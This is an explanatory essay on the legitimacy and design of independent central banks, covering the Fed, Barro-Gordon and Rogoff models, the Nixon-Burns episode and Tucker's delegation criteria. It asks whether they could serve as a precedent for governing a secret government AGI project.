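# Independent central banks as a model for governing a secret AGI project

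## What is an independent central bank, and what does legitimacy mean here?

An independent central bank is a public body that sets a country's monetary policy, chiefly its short-term interest rates, under a legal mandate and without taking instructions from elected officials. Examples include the Federal Reserve ("the Fed") in the United States, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB). The people who vote on interest rates at these institutions are not elected to the job, but their votes affect mortgage payments, whether firms build factories and how many people have work. Most democracies accept this arrangement. Van ’t Klooster's *Central Banks* (2025) counts at least 78 national constitutions that refer to the central bank's status, and most central banks today operate at arm's length from elected governments.

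The Federal Reserve's independence is an odd arrangement because no elected official votes on interest rates, even just before an election. On October 28, 2026, six days before congressional elections, the Fed's rate-setting committee kept its main interest rate between 3.75 and 4 percent. It had raised the rate in September for the first time in three years, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high* (2026). Two members, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, wanted to raise it again in October. President Trump had already tried to fire Cook, as Gioino noted in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (2026). Kevin Warsh, who had been chair for five months, told reporters that nobody had mentioned politics during the two days of meetings, according to Daly's *Fed Delivers an October Surprise on Strategy, Not Politics*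 (2026).

### What the Fed does and how Congress built it

Commercial banks pay one another with reserves, which are the balances they keep in accounts at the central bank. The federal funds rate is the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. The Fed steers it by setting the interest it pays banks on their reserves and the interest it pays when it borrows money. A lender has little reason to accept much less from another bank than the Fed will pay, so the market rate stays inside a band a quarter of a percentage point wide. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2026) explains that higher rates discourage spending on houses, cars and machinery, and also move the value of the dollar. Commercial banks create most of the money in circulation when they make loans, so a central bank's control over the quantity of money is largely indirect.

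The Congressional Research Service calls interest rate policy a blunt instrument because the Fed cannot aim a rate at a particular region, industry or income group. This makes it easier to leave the rate to unelected officials, because they can't use it to reward their friends. But a rise still helps savers and hurts borrowers, so the rate isn't neutral.

The Fed also supervises many banks, runs payment systems and acts as lender of last resort, which means lending to banks (and in a crisis to other firms) that cannot raise cash elsewhere. It is less independent in these roles. Emergency lending puts public money at risk and involves choosing who gets it, as Stanley Fischer pointed out in *The Independent Bank of England* (2017), a speech from the end of his time as the Fed's vice chair. Since the 2008 crisis, the Fed has needed the Treasury's approval for emergency lending programs. So when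 people speak of an independent Fed, they mostly mean its power over interest rates.

Seven governors in Washington run the Federal Reserve System. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for 14-year terms, which they cannot renew. The terms are staggered and expire in even-numbered years. The San Francisco Fed's *What is the Fed* links this design to shielding governors from political pressure. A president can therefore fill two of the seven seats in a four-year term, and more if governors leave early. A president can dismiss most political appointees at will but can remove a governor only "for cause". The president picks the chair and two vice chairs from among the governors, for four years at a time.

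The Board of Governors oversees twelve regional Federal Reserve banks, in which private banks own stock. Those private banks choose two-thirds of each regional bank's directors, and the directors choose its president, subject to the governors' approval. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates. Its twelve voting members are the seven governors, the president of the New York Fed, and four of the other eleven regional presidents in rotation. Five of the twelve are therefore neither appointed by the U.S. president nor confirmed by the Senate.

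The Fed also funds itself. Its income comes mainly from interest on the government securities it holds, and it gives what is left after expenses to the Treasury (it has made losses since September 2022, so there has been less to hand over). Congress does not set its annual budget, so it cannot punish an unpopular rate decision by cutting the Fed's funds. Congress does get information and a chance to ask questions. In explaining its status as "independent within the government", the Federal Reserve says that the chair testifies and that the Board submits a report on monetary policy twice a year and publishes minutes and audited accounts.

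Congress designed this system in stages. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 created the regional banks and a supervising board chaired by the secretary of the treasury. The Banking Act of 1935 removed the secretary from the board, introduced the 14-year terms and gave the FOMC its present form. The Roosevelt administration's first draft would have let the president replace four of the board's seven members at will, but the Senate rewrote it after months of hostile testimony, as Richardson, Komai and Gou recount in *Banking Act of 1935*. Despite its legal independence, the Fed had little independence in practice for some years after that. In 1942 it agreed to hold down the government's borrowing costs to help pay for the war, and President Truman still wanted it to do so when inflation reached an annualized 21 percent in February 1951. The Treasury-Fed Accord of March 1951 ended the commitment,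 and Romero, in *The Treasury-Fed Accord*, treats it as the foundation of the modern Fed.

The usual economic argument for keeping politicians at this distance is time inconsistency. A government that promises low inflation today will be tempted to break the promise later, for instance before an election.

### Who chooses the goal

Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer introduced the terms "goal independence" and "instrument independence" for central banks in the 1990s. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* defines goal independence as the freedom to set the final goals of monetary policy. A bank with goal independence could decide, for example, that steady output matters more than steady prices, and act accordingly. A bank has instrument independence when it is free to choose how to reach its goals. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence at the time, because a contract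 with the government spelled out its goals. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither kind.

Fischer argued that central banks should have instrument independence but not goal independence. They should set interest rates themselves because doing so takes technical judgment, and because a bank that cannot set rates cannot be responsible for the result. But their goals should reflect what society wants, and in a democracy unelected officials should not choose them.

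The Bank of England comes closest to that ideal. Parliament defines its objectives, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, sets the inflation target, which was 2 percent a year on the consumer price index when Fischer spoke in 2017. Since 1997 the Bank's own committee has decided what interest rate will meet the target. According to van 't Klooster, the Bank is the only major central bank that receives its target from the treasury.

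American law is vaguer. Congress told the Fed to pursue "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates", but it attached no number to any of these goals and gave no rule for what to do when they conflict. The 2 percent inflation goal is the FOMC's own reading of "stable prices", first published in 2012. In Europe, governments wrote the aim of price stability into the treaties and forbade the ECB to seek or take instructions from anyone. *The Politics of Monetary Union and the Democratic Legitimacy of the ECB* (Diessner, 2023) describes how the ECB then decided for itself what price stability would mean as a target.

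"Politicians choose the ends and experts choose the means" is a fair description of the Bank of England. It is partly an idealization for the Fed and the ECB, which themselves turned phrases such as "stable prices" into numerical targets. Debelle and Fischer judged that the Fed's loose statute left it with "considerable goal independence", and Diessner reports that scholars have found a degree of it at the ECB too. Fischer later thought that who sets the inflation target had not mattered much so far, since the Fed and the Bank of England had both ended up at 2 percent and behaved in similar ways.

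### A right to rule, and being accepted

Legitimacy can be normative or sociological. A body has normative legitimacy if it has a right to rule, which entitles it to make decisions that bind people, including those who would have decided otherwise. It has sociological legitimacy if people accept that it is entitled to decide. Polls can measure this acceptance, but they can't establish a right to rule. For example, a general who seizes power may be very popular and have no right to govern, while a court with flawless legal standing may lose the public's confidence after one hated judgment.

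In his September 2026 speech *The institutional form of independent central banks*, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked why an unelected institution should have such significant authority and why society should trust it. His answer to the first question was that Parliament defines the Bank's objectives, grants its powers and can change either, and that the Bank must account to a parliamentary committee for what it does.

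Bailey was more guarded about trust. The speech drew on the eighteenth-century French philosopher Montesquieu, who held that institutions able to restrain a ruler need a standing in society that builds up over time. Bailey conceded that central banks have no such deep social roots. A central bank that became identified with a particular industry or political movement would undermine the case for its independence.

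A central banker has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the answer about authority is incomplete. The Bank holds its powers lawfully because Parliament delegated them, but that doesn't show that Parliament was right to do so, or that it could properly delegate any power it liked on the same terms. Paul Tucker, a former central banker, has tried to set out which powers a legislature may delegate and on what conditions.

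### Input, output and throughput

The best-known accounts of where a right to rule comes from grew out of debates about the European Union. In the 1999 book *Governing in Europe*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources. Under input legitimacy, or government *by* the people, decisions are binding because citizens took part in making them, directly or through representatives. Under output legitimacy, or government *for* the people, decisions are binding because they solve shared problems well.

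Input and output legitimacy require different things of a society, as Moravcsik and Sangiovanni explain in *On Democracy and "Public Interest" in the European Union*. Under majority rule somebody always loses, and Scharpf thought that losers accept defeat only where people trust one another and feel that they belong together. Output legitimacy requires only common interests, not a common identity. Scharpf believed Europeans lacked a shared identity, so the EU would have to justify itself mainly by results. He had no objection in principle to giving some decisions to unelected bodies, and he considered central banks a normal example, along with constitutional courts and criminal prosecutors.

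Moravcsik and Sangiovanni objected that anyone who justifies an institution by its results needs an account of which results are good, and people often disagree about that when there are trade-offs. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, for example, was famous for keeping inflation low, but Debelle and Fischer observed that it had presided over two big recessions since 1980 in order to do so. Whether that is a good result depends on how much importance one gives to avoiding unemployment.

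Scharpf's two sources of legitimacy cover what goes into a political system and what comes out, but little of what happens in between. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010), Vivien Schmidt added a third, throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process. It depends on whether officials work efficiently and answer for their decisions, whether citizens can get information, and whether organized groups outside government are heard.

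Diessner gives an example of each from the ECB. Its input legitimacy comes from the treaties, which elected governments concluded and voters in several countries approved by referendum. Its output legitimacy comes from keeping prices stable. For throughput legitimacy, its president appears before a committee of the European Parliament every quarter. Wim Duisenberg, the first president, half-jokingly promised members of the Parliament, "I will fully inform you after the event". These hearings are a fairly weak form of accountability because the Parliament cannot reward or punish the bank.

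Scharpf and Schmidt both treat the sources of legitimacy as complements. Schmidt holds that a good process cannot make up for missing participation or poor results. Diessner argues that the ECB has nevertheless tried to substitute one source for another when convenient. It relied almost entirely on results in its early years, interpreted its mandate more loosely during the euro crisis, and turned to openness and accountability only after critics attacked that interpretation. Diessner doubts that this turn will be enough in the long run.

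Central banks draw legitimacy from input as well as output because elected legislators set their mandates, though scholars often cite the ECB as a body justified by its performance. *Resisting the Siren Song of Easy Money* (Kovner, 2026) makes this point about the United States, where Congress deliberately chose to make the central bank independent. Kovner is a Fed official, but the record of 1935 supports the claim. The administration proposed presidential control, witnesses attacked the proposal in Senate hearings, and the senators voted for something else. The amount of input that continues after the founding varies. Congress can amend the Federal Reserve Act by ordinary legislation, and Parliament can do the same for the Bank of England. The ECB's mandate is set by treaties that member states can change only together, so citizens' input there was close to a one-off.

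A secret AGI project would be an effort, run or controlled by a government, to build artificial general intelligence, which is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. The work would be classified, and perhaps the project's existence would be too. Like a central bank, the project would give a few unelected people great power. Its defenders could cite central banks as a precedent in which legislators set the aim, experts pursue it insulated from daily politics, and good results vindicate both. The precedent helps their case less the more a central bank's legitimacy comes from things that secrecy would take away, such as a public mandate and results that anyone can check.

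## Why would a democracy give up direct control of money?

Many countries gave their central banks more independence in the 1990s, after high inflation in the 1970s and early 1980s. Walsh's *Central bank independence* (2005), a survey of the research, gives economists much of the credit. They had a theory of why governments that control money produce too much inflation, and data showing that countries with more independent central banks had less inflation. The theory is more surprising than the data because it applies even if politicians are well informed and want what the public wants.

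### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Time inconsistency is the problem that the best policy to announce today is one the policymaker will be tempted to abandon later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explain it with the example of a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once families have moved in, the government's best choice is to protect them, and everyone can see this in advance. So people build there anyway, and the army's engineers end up building the dams.

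Patents are another example. Once somebody has invented a new product, it would be most efficient to let every factory copy it. But if a government did this each time, soon few people would bother to invent anything. So governments promise inventors, in law, a fixed number of years of protection. A legal ban on building on the flood plain would work the same way.

Kydland and Prescott assumed that everyone agrees on the goal and that the government knows exactly what its actions will do. Even then, a government that picks the best action at each moment gets a worse result than one that binds itself, because people plan around what they expect it to do. They concluded that policymakers should not have discretion, though not because "they are stupid or evil".

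Their remedy was a rule, such as steady growth in the money supply. Congress could legislate such rules with a two-year delay, so that nobody could change them on impulse. They also wanted the rules to be simple, so that any departure would be obvious to the public. Other economists later developed the idea of handing monetary policy to independent experts as a substitute for a fixed rule.

### The inflation promise in numbers

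Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, turned Kydland and Prescott's remarks on inflation into what became the standard model (the journal version came out in 1983). They wrote it in terms of unemployment, but it is a little simpler with output. The first equation says what output will be:

y = y* + a(π − πᵉ)

Here y is output, and y* is its natural level, meaning what the economy produces when inflation is as expected. Inflation is π, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed on their wages. If prices rise faster than expected, wages are worth less than workers bargained for, so labor is cheaper and firms hire more. The number a measures how strong this effect is.

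The second equation gives society's loss, which the policymaker tries to make as small as possible:

L = ½π² + ½λ(y − y* − k)²

Inflation harms society, and so does any gap between output and the level society wants, which is k above the natural level. Barro and Gordon attribute k to income taxes and unemployment benefits, which lead people to work less than would be best for everyone. The weight λ measures how much society cares about output compared with inflation, and the policymaker has the same λ.

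Take λ = 0.5, a = 1 and k = 4, with everything in percentage points, and suppose the government promises zero inflation. If people believe the promise and the government keeps it, output stays at its natural level and the loss is ½ × 0.5 × 4² = 4. But once people have agreed their wages, the government can do better by breaking its word. Minimizing L while treating πᵉ as fixed gives

π = (λa²πᵉ + λak) / (1 + λa²)

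which with these numbers is (4 + πᵉ)/3. If people expect zero inflation, the government's best choice is 1.33. Output rises by 1.33 as well and the loss falls to 2.67.

Workers can do the same calculation. If they expect inflation of 1.33, the government will choose 1.78, and if they expect 1.78, it will choose a higher rate still. Expectations settle only at π = λak = 2, where the government no longer gains from a surprise. Nobody is surprised by then, so output is back at its natural level, society gains nothing from the 2 points of inflation, and the loss is ½ × 2² + 4 = 6.

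Even a well-meaning government has to make people believe its promise of zero inflation before they set their wages. If they expect inflation of 2 and the government delivers zero, output falls 2 points below its natural level and the loss is 9.

Better expertise wouldn't help either, because the policymaker in this model already understands the economy perfectly. If the government appointed the best economist in the country, who shared the public's priorities and had full discretion, inflation would still be 2. The case for delegation here therefore rests on the difficulty of making a credible commitment, which is a promise others believe because breaking it has been made difficult or damaging to whoever made it. Paul Tucker's conditions for delegating power draw on the same idea. Anyone using this argument to justify another insulated body, including a secret AGI project, would have to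 identify which promise elected officials would be tempted to break, since showing that experts know more wouldn't be enough.

Governments are tempted to create inflation to shrink the real value of their debt, as well as to reduce unemployment. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) calculated that with about $1 trillion of US public debt in 1981, each extra percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. That was slightly more than the Federal Reserve's total revenue from creating money that year.

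The same paper showed that concern for its reputation can partly hold a government to its promise without any new institution. Suppose a government that breaks its promise faces one year of distrust, in which people expect the higher inflation and get it. With the numbers above, cheating gains 1.33 this year and loses 2 next year. A government will keep its promise if it discounts next year's losses by less than a third, but one that faces an election in six months may hardly care about next year. In Barro and Gordon's own version, the gain and the later loss are equal, so even slight impatience rules out zero inflation, and the economy ends up somewhere between the ideal rule and full discretion. This is one reason to prefer officials with long terms, like the Fed's governors, since they will still be in office when the loss comes.

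### Appointing someone who minds inflation more

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argued that society can benefit from choosing a central banker who does not share its preferences. Suppose the banker cares much less about output than the public does, with a λ of 0.1 instead of 0.5. Inflation is then 0.1 × 1 × 4 = 0.4. Society's loss, judged by its own λ, is ½ × 0.4² + 4 = 4.08, almost as low as under a kept promise. Economists call such a central banker "conservative", but the term has nothing to do with party politics.

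The drawback is that a conservative banker does less to protect output when a shock hits the economy. *Independence and Accountability*, a Bank of England paper by Briault, Haldane and King (1996), compares the main proposals in a single model with supply shocks, events such as a failed harvest that change how much the economy can produce. The shock arrives after people have agreed their wages but before the central bank acts. Suppose it would lower output by 3 points if inflation did not change. A policymaker who shares the public's preferences lets inflation rise from 2 to 3, which limits the fall in output to 2 points. The conservative banker lets inflation rise only from 0.4 to about 0.67, so output falls by 2.73 points and more people lose their jobs than the public would have chosen. A banker who cared only about inflation would accept the full 3-point fall, so Rogoff's ideal banker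 puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

*Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh, 1995) showed a way around this trade-off, in theory. The banker shares the public's preferences but pays a penalty for each point of inflation. With the numbers above, a penalty of 2 per point exactly cancels the temptation to inflate. The penalty per point is the same in good times and bad, so the banker still responds to shocks as the public would want. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (Svensson, 1995) showed that a government can get the same result by giving the bank an inflation target below the rate society wants.

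The table applies the same numbers to each arrangement. The last column assumes supply shocks with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points of output.

| Arrangement | Average inflation | Society's loss without shocks | Society's average loss with shocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discretion | 2 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Inflation fixed at zero | 0 | 4 | 6.25 |
| Conservative banker (λ = 0.1) | 0.4 | 4.08 | 5.98 |
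| Penalty contract | 0 | 4 | 5.5 |

Briault and colleagues likewise rank the contract first and the conservative banker second. The ranking below the contract depends on the size of the shocks. If the shocks had a standard deviation above about 6.6 points, this particular banker would do worse than plain discretion.

Pohoață, Diaconașu and Negru (2023), in *The independence of Central Banks, a reductio ad impossibile*, object that nobody has ever seen a contract of Walsh's kind. That's a little unfair, because in the 1990s New Zealand had a contract with its central bank under which the governor could be dismissed. But dismissal is a much cruder penalty than Walsh's charge for each point of inflation.

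A legislature that can appoint a conservative banker can also overrule or replace that banker once people have agreed their wages. If people expect this, they will expect the inflation too, and the appointment will achieve nothing. Delegation therefore has to be hard to undo quickly, but a democracy will want to be able to undo it eventually. Briault and colleagues describe a compromise, proposed by the economist Susanne Lohmann, in which the government may override the bank when a shock is large enough. Canada and the Netherlands both gave ministers roughly this power.

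### Do independent central banks have lower inflation?

To test the theory, researchers score central bank laws for independence and compare the scores with inflation. The most widely used index, by Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, gives a bank a higher score if

- its governor has a long term and is safe from dismissal,
- it makes policy without the government,
- its charter puts price stability first, and
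- the government can borrow little from it.

On data from the 1980s, Switzerland scored highest and Germany came close behind.

In rich countries, higher independence scores do go with lower inflation. An early study by Bade and Parkin of twelve developed countries between 1972 and 1986 found lower inflation where the central bank had more political independence, such as control of its own instruments. Financial independence, such as control of its own budget, made no significant difference. In data from the 1970s, according to Walsh's survey, having the independence of Germany's Bundesbank rather than that of the Bank of England at the time was associated with average inflation 4 percentage points lower.

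Alesina and Summers reported in 1993 that countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, and that their growth and employment were no more volatile than in other countries. Walsh notes that independence "appeared to be a free lunch".

This result favors independent central banks but fits poorly with Rogoff's model, which predicts larger swings in output. Independent banks may cause fewer disturbances of their own, which makes up for their weaker response to shocks. Or they may differ from governments not by disliking inflation more, but by not trying to push output above its natural level. In the model, this means setting k to zero, which removes the excess inflation without any loss of flexibility. The data therefore support the link between independence and low inflation better than they support the best-known explanation for it.

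It is also unclear whether independence causes the low inflation. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that a strong political constituency against inflation produces both. Where such a constituency exists, politicians protect the central bank and would probably have kept inflation low anyway. Where there is none, a new central bank law will change little. Germany fits either explanation. The Bundesbank was very independent, but people also say that the hyperinflation of the 1920s left Germans with a lasting dislike of rising prices. Campillo and Miron tried in 1997 to control for other differences between countries and found that central bank independence explained little of the difference in inflation.

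In developing countries, legal independence is not associated with lower inflation. Countries that frequently replace their central bank governors do tend to have high inflation, but the politicians who fire governors may be causing it, or they may be firing governors who failed to stop it.

The kind of independence also seems to matter. Debelle and Fischer found that inflation was lowest where the government set the goal and the bank chose the means, although Walsh describes their results as weak. Briault and colleagues likewise report that inflation is most closely related to measures of instrument independence, the bank's freedom to choose the means, and that rules for appointing governors and board members seem to have little relation to it. If so, a government can keep the choice of goal and still get the benefit of lower inflation. The comparisons are too rough to settle this, since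 they cover few countries and the independence scores depend on researchers' judgments about which legal provisions matter most.

### Nixon, Burns and the 1972 election

Researchers can also study cause and effect by following one central bank as political pressure on it rises and falls. The best-known case is President Richard Nixon's treatment of Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1970. Nixon believed a weak economy had cost him the 1960 election and did not want that to happen again in 1972. Burns was a friend who had advised him on economics in the White House. At Burns's swearing-in, Nixon joked that he hoped Burns would conclude, independently, "that my views are the ones that should be followed".

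*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) collects the evidence of what came next. Nixon and Burns met or spoke 34 times in the second half of 1971. In a private diary that became public only in 2008, Burns wrote in March 1971 that he was convinced "the President will do anything to be reelected". That autumn he recorded a stern letter from Nixon urging him to expand the money supply. Nixon also taped his own conversations. In February 1972 he reminded Burns that monetary policy works with a delay and told him, "I really don't care what you do in April". He cared about policy in the months before April because it would affect the economy in November, when he was up for reelection.

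Burns never wrote that he gave in, but other evidence suggests that he did. Christina and David Romer estimate that monetary policy in the last quarter of 1971 was looser by more than 1.5 percentage points than economic conditions would explain. Other members of the FOMC noticed, and 20 of the 22 dissenting votes between Burns's arrival and the election were for tighter policy. From then until Nixon resigned, 12 of the 17 dissents were for easier policy.

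The Fed historian Robert Hetzel accepts that Nixon applied pressure but argues that Burns blamed inflation on things like union power, and so didn't think loose money would do much harm. Drechsel points out that Hetzel wrote before the diary was public. The two accounts are compatible, though, since a chairman with those beliefs would have been easier to persuade.

To estimate what such pressure does to the economy, Drechsel went through the daily schedules of every president from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings, calls and other contacts with Fed officials. Nixon had 160 of them and Bill Clinton had 6. A contact isn't proof of pressure, because a president may want advice in a recession. Drechsel therefore used a statistical model to look for a pattern in which contacts go up, interest rates fall and prices rise, and assumed that pressure was the main reason for the jump in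 contacts in late 1971.

Drechsel estimates that ten extra contacts between the president and Fed officials in a quarter lower interest rates by about 1 percentage point and leave prices about 4 percent higher after several years. Half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7 percent over the following decade. Drechsel found no clear gain in output and no fall in unemployment, so presidents who pressure the Fed don't seem to get the boom they want. He also found signs of pressure under Johnson, Ford and Carter, but almost none under Clinton.

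These estimates depend on strong assumptions. Drechsel assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, so only the continued rise afterwards is a finding. Without the assumption about 1971, the estimated effect on prices is near zero after three quarters and very uncertain. Adding a second episode, Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s, gives similar results, which makes it less likely that the finding reflects something peculiar to Nixon. Political pressure also can't explain all of the inflation of the 1970s, since US prices doubled between 1971 and 1981. The count also misses pressure that doesn't involve a meeting. Donald Trump had only nine recorded contacts with the Fed chair in his first term, but he also pressured the Fed through his tweets.

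Barro and Gordon's model predicts higher prices and no extra output when people see an expansion coming. Drechsel finds that presidential pressure raises expected inflation much more than an ordinary interest rate cut does, and that newspapers discuss the pressure widely. If a president could pressure the Fed in complete secrecy, the effect should look like that of any other unexpected rate cut.

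Nixon's motives differed from those of the policymaker in the model, who wants only what the public wants. Insulation could help with both problems, by making promises more believable and by keeping a president's election campaign out of interest rate decisions. But the Fed already had most of its legal protections in 1971, and they did not stop Nixon from appointing Burns, a friend, and calling him whenever he liked. Burns was an experienced economist and saw clearly what the president was doing.

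## On what terms do defenders call insulated power legitimate?

Lower inflation is a benefit, but providing it doesn't give anybody a right to rule. An army might run the railways better than the transport ministry, and most people would still object if it took them over. So defenders of independent central banks have to explain which powers elected politicians may hand over, and on what terms. The best-known explanations come from Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who wrote mostly about the European Union, and from two former central bankers, Alan Blinder and Paul Tucker.

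### Efficiency and redistribution

Majone separated problems of efficiency from problems of redistribution. A policy that stops a water company from abusing its monopoly, or keeps the currency stable, can leave almost everyone better off. A change to pensions or income tax usually makes some people richer at the expense of others. Majone thought elected politicians should decide problems of redistribution, because these depend on judgments about fairness. He thought problems of efficiency could go to bodies outside majority control, which the public can judge by their results.

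A parliament could hire experts and keep the decision itself, so its reason for delegating even these problems isn't obvious. *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone, 1998) notes that politicians manage to write very detailed tax laws. Legislators may delegate to save time or avoid blame, but Majone thought the main reason today is credibility. An elected majority cannot bind the next one, so people who have to plan beyond the next election have little reason to trust its promises.

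Public utilities have this problem too. Once a company has laid pipes under a city, it can't move them, so politicians can win votes by forcing its prices below cost. Companies that expect this will not invest. American cities regulated their own utilities in the nineteenth century, but between 1907 and 1922 nearly thirty states set up commissions to regulate them instead. Majone cites historians who think the states wanted to stop cities from scaring off investors.

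Efficiency and redistribution are hard to separate in practice. An environmental rule can destroy jobs, and a decision to block a merger can wreck a government's industrial policy. Majone accepted this and argued that elected politicians should settle such conflicts, overruling the agency if necessary, as long as they do it openly and by a known procedure. Interest rates also create winners and losers, so some critics deny that monetary policy is a problem of efficiency at all.

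### Why not taxes too?

In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), Blinder compared two government jobs he had held. When he was an economic adviser in the White House, discussions began with the merits of a policy but soon moved to interest groups, committee chairs and the "message". At the Fed, where he became vice chair in 1994, people rarely mentioned such things and considered partisan talk bad manners. Blinder attributed the difference to the conditions people worked under, not to the Fed having smarter or more honest staff.

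His defense of the Fed was mainly that independence works. Monetary policy is somewhat technical, though he considered this the least important reason. Its effects also take a long time to arrive, and the pain of fighting inflation comes well before the benefit. But as he repeated this defense, "a nasty little thought kept creeping through my head": tax policy is also technical, its effects take years to arrive, and the pain often comes before the benefit. If the argument justified an independent Fed, it also seemed to justify an independent tax authority.

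Blinder responded by suggesting that Congress might hand over more power, though one could instead take this as a reason to doubt the case for the Fed. Congress would decide whether to tax income or consumption, which activities to encourage and how much to redistribute. Appointed professionals would then design the tax code, either with limited powers of their own or as a single package that Congress could accept or reject. He cited the commission that chose which military bases to close after Congress had failed to agree on a list. Congress voted on the whole list at once, so no member could rescue a local base by amendment.

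The base-closing example supports only the weaker version of the proposal, because Congress still had the final say on the list, whereas it does not vote on interest rates. Blinder argued that lobbying does the most damage when a policy affects identifiable groups, as tax breaks do, which is a reason to give those decisions to experts. But he recognized that these decisions also depend most on judgments about who deserves to win, and experts have no special authority to make those judgments. He added that scientific evidence on public policy is rarely conclusive and that technocrats have political views of their own.

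Asked how a believer in democracy can justify giving such power to unelected people, Blinder answered "warily". He then gave five reasons for accepting the Fed's independence:

1. Congress delegated the power by a democratic vote and can take it back.
2. Elected politicians chose the Fed's basic goals.
3. Elected politicians appoint the people at the top.
4. The Fed owes the public honesty, some openness and an explanation of what it is doing.
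5. Political authorities can reverse its decisions in extreme circumstances.

Blinder thought the Fed did badly on the fourth condition, and he often criticized its secrecy while in office. On the fifth, he wrote in 1997 that Congress had never overturned an interest rate decision and that no president had removed a governor for cause. President Trump's attempt to fire Governor Lisa Cook has since put removal in dispute.

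### Legitimacy that survives failure

Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, worked out the most detailed set of conditions in *Unelected Power*. The book starts from the fact that every institution will sometimes fail badly. Voters can throw out an elected government that fails and keep their faith in the system, but they can't vote out a central banker. If people accept a central bank only because inflation is low, they have no reason to accept it after a bad year. The bank therefore has to fit a society's deeper political values, which for Tucker include democracy, the rule of law and the separation of powers.

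Tucker rejected expertise as a sufficient reason for independence, because experts can publicly advise politicians who lack knowledge and let them decide. Like Majone, he thought the reason had to be a problem of credible commitment. But he noticed, as Blinder had, that most of government faces such problems. A commitment problem alone would justify far too much delegation, so he added further conditions.

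Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, also gives a constitutional argument for keeping control of money away from presidents and prime ministers. Centuries ago, England's Parliament insisted on approving any extra taxes the monarch wanted. A government that can print money can get around this approval, because surprise inflation works like a tax that no legislature voted for. Tucker concludes that the elected executive is the last body that should hold the power to create money. This leaves open who should hold it. A committee of Congress could, but its members would face elections, and the commitment problem would return. A gold standard could take the decision away from everyone, but Tucker doubts that voters would now tolerate the swings in employment it brings.

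The economist Lawrence Summers told Tucker in 2017 that the usual case for independence had weakened. He argued that the main problem was now too little inflation, so nobody needed protection from politicians who wanted more, and that monetary policy had become more entangled with government borrowing and the allocation of credit. Tucker replied that politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus that followed the 2008 crisis. Low interest rates are unpopular with savers, who vote in large numbers, and the public might have suspected a government of planning to inflate away its debts. Summers's point about low inflation no longer applied once high inflation returned in 2021, but that did not resolve his concern about borrowing and credit.

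### Seven criteria for delegating

Tucker's principles take up four pages of his book, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints. They apply to any "independent agency", meaning a public body that controls its own instruments in pursuit of a public goal and is insulated from short-term politics. A legislature should create one only after wide public debate, and only if all seven of these conditions hold:

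1. Legislators can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences are fairly stable, and the problem imposes a major cost on society.
3. Government has trouble committing itself credibly to a settled policy.
4. There is good reason to expect the agency's instruments to work, and there are experts outside the agency.
5. The agency won't have to make big choices about who gains and who loses or about society's values, and its choices won't materially shift political power.
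6. Legislative committees can oversee how well the agency does its job and, separately, whether the whole arrangement is working.
7. Society can give officials enough esteem or prestige to keep them loyal to the goal.

The second and fifth conditions rule out most of the policies that the third would allow. Tucker thought public preferences were settled enough to delegate financial stability, but not environmental policy. He gave tax and social security as examples of policies with distributional choices too big for an independent agency. Here he disagrees with Blinder. Blinder thought Congress could make the distributional choices first and leave the details to experts, but the details of a tax code often determine who pays.

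The seventh condition exists because officials must want to keep the promise. Economists after Kydland and Prescott mostly assumed that a policymaker with a rule would follow it. Tucker thinks officials will do so if they care more about their reputation for delivering the mandate than about short-term popularity or their next job. This works only if outsiders can tell whether officials have delivered and their peers admire them for delivering. Tucker admits that top central bankers can now become world famous whatever they achieve, which makes fame a poor reward for doing the job well.

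The criteria can show that an existing agency has too much independence or too little. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that Congress created after the 2008 crisis, got its money from the Fed rather than through annual votes in Congress. Tucker thought Congress had delegated too much to it. Money and Banking agrees that consumer protection is politically very sensitive, and points out that it was unclear by what standard Congress should judge the bureau's performance. If an agency could never meet the criteria, Tucker would return its powers to political control.

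### Five precepts for designing the agency

A policy that passes the criteria still needs a well-designed agency, for which Tucker has five "design precepts":

1. Elected legislators state the agency's purpose, objectives, powers and limits.
2. The law says who will use the powers and by what procedures.
3. The agency publishes the principles by which it plans to use its discretion.
4. The agency is open enough for elected representatives to monitor and debate both its work and the design of the system.
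5. There are rules for what happens when a disaster takes the agency to the limits of its powers, including how democratic accountability works then.

Each precept has more specific requirements. Under the first, the public must be able to understand the objective, and outsiders must be able to monitor whether the agency meets it. If there are several objectives, the law should rank them, so that the agency pursues the second only as far as the first allows. Officials need secure jobs and a budget that politicians rarely have to approve. The agency must not write criminal laws or bring criminal prosecutions.

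The second precept calls for a committee whose members have equal votes and long, staggered terms. More than one elected politician must have a say in appointments, so that nobody can fill the committee with allies. Tucker calls this a "dual key".

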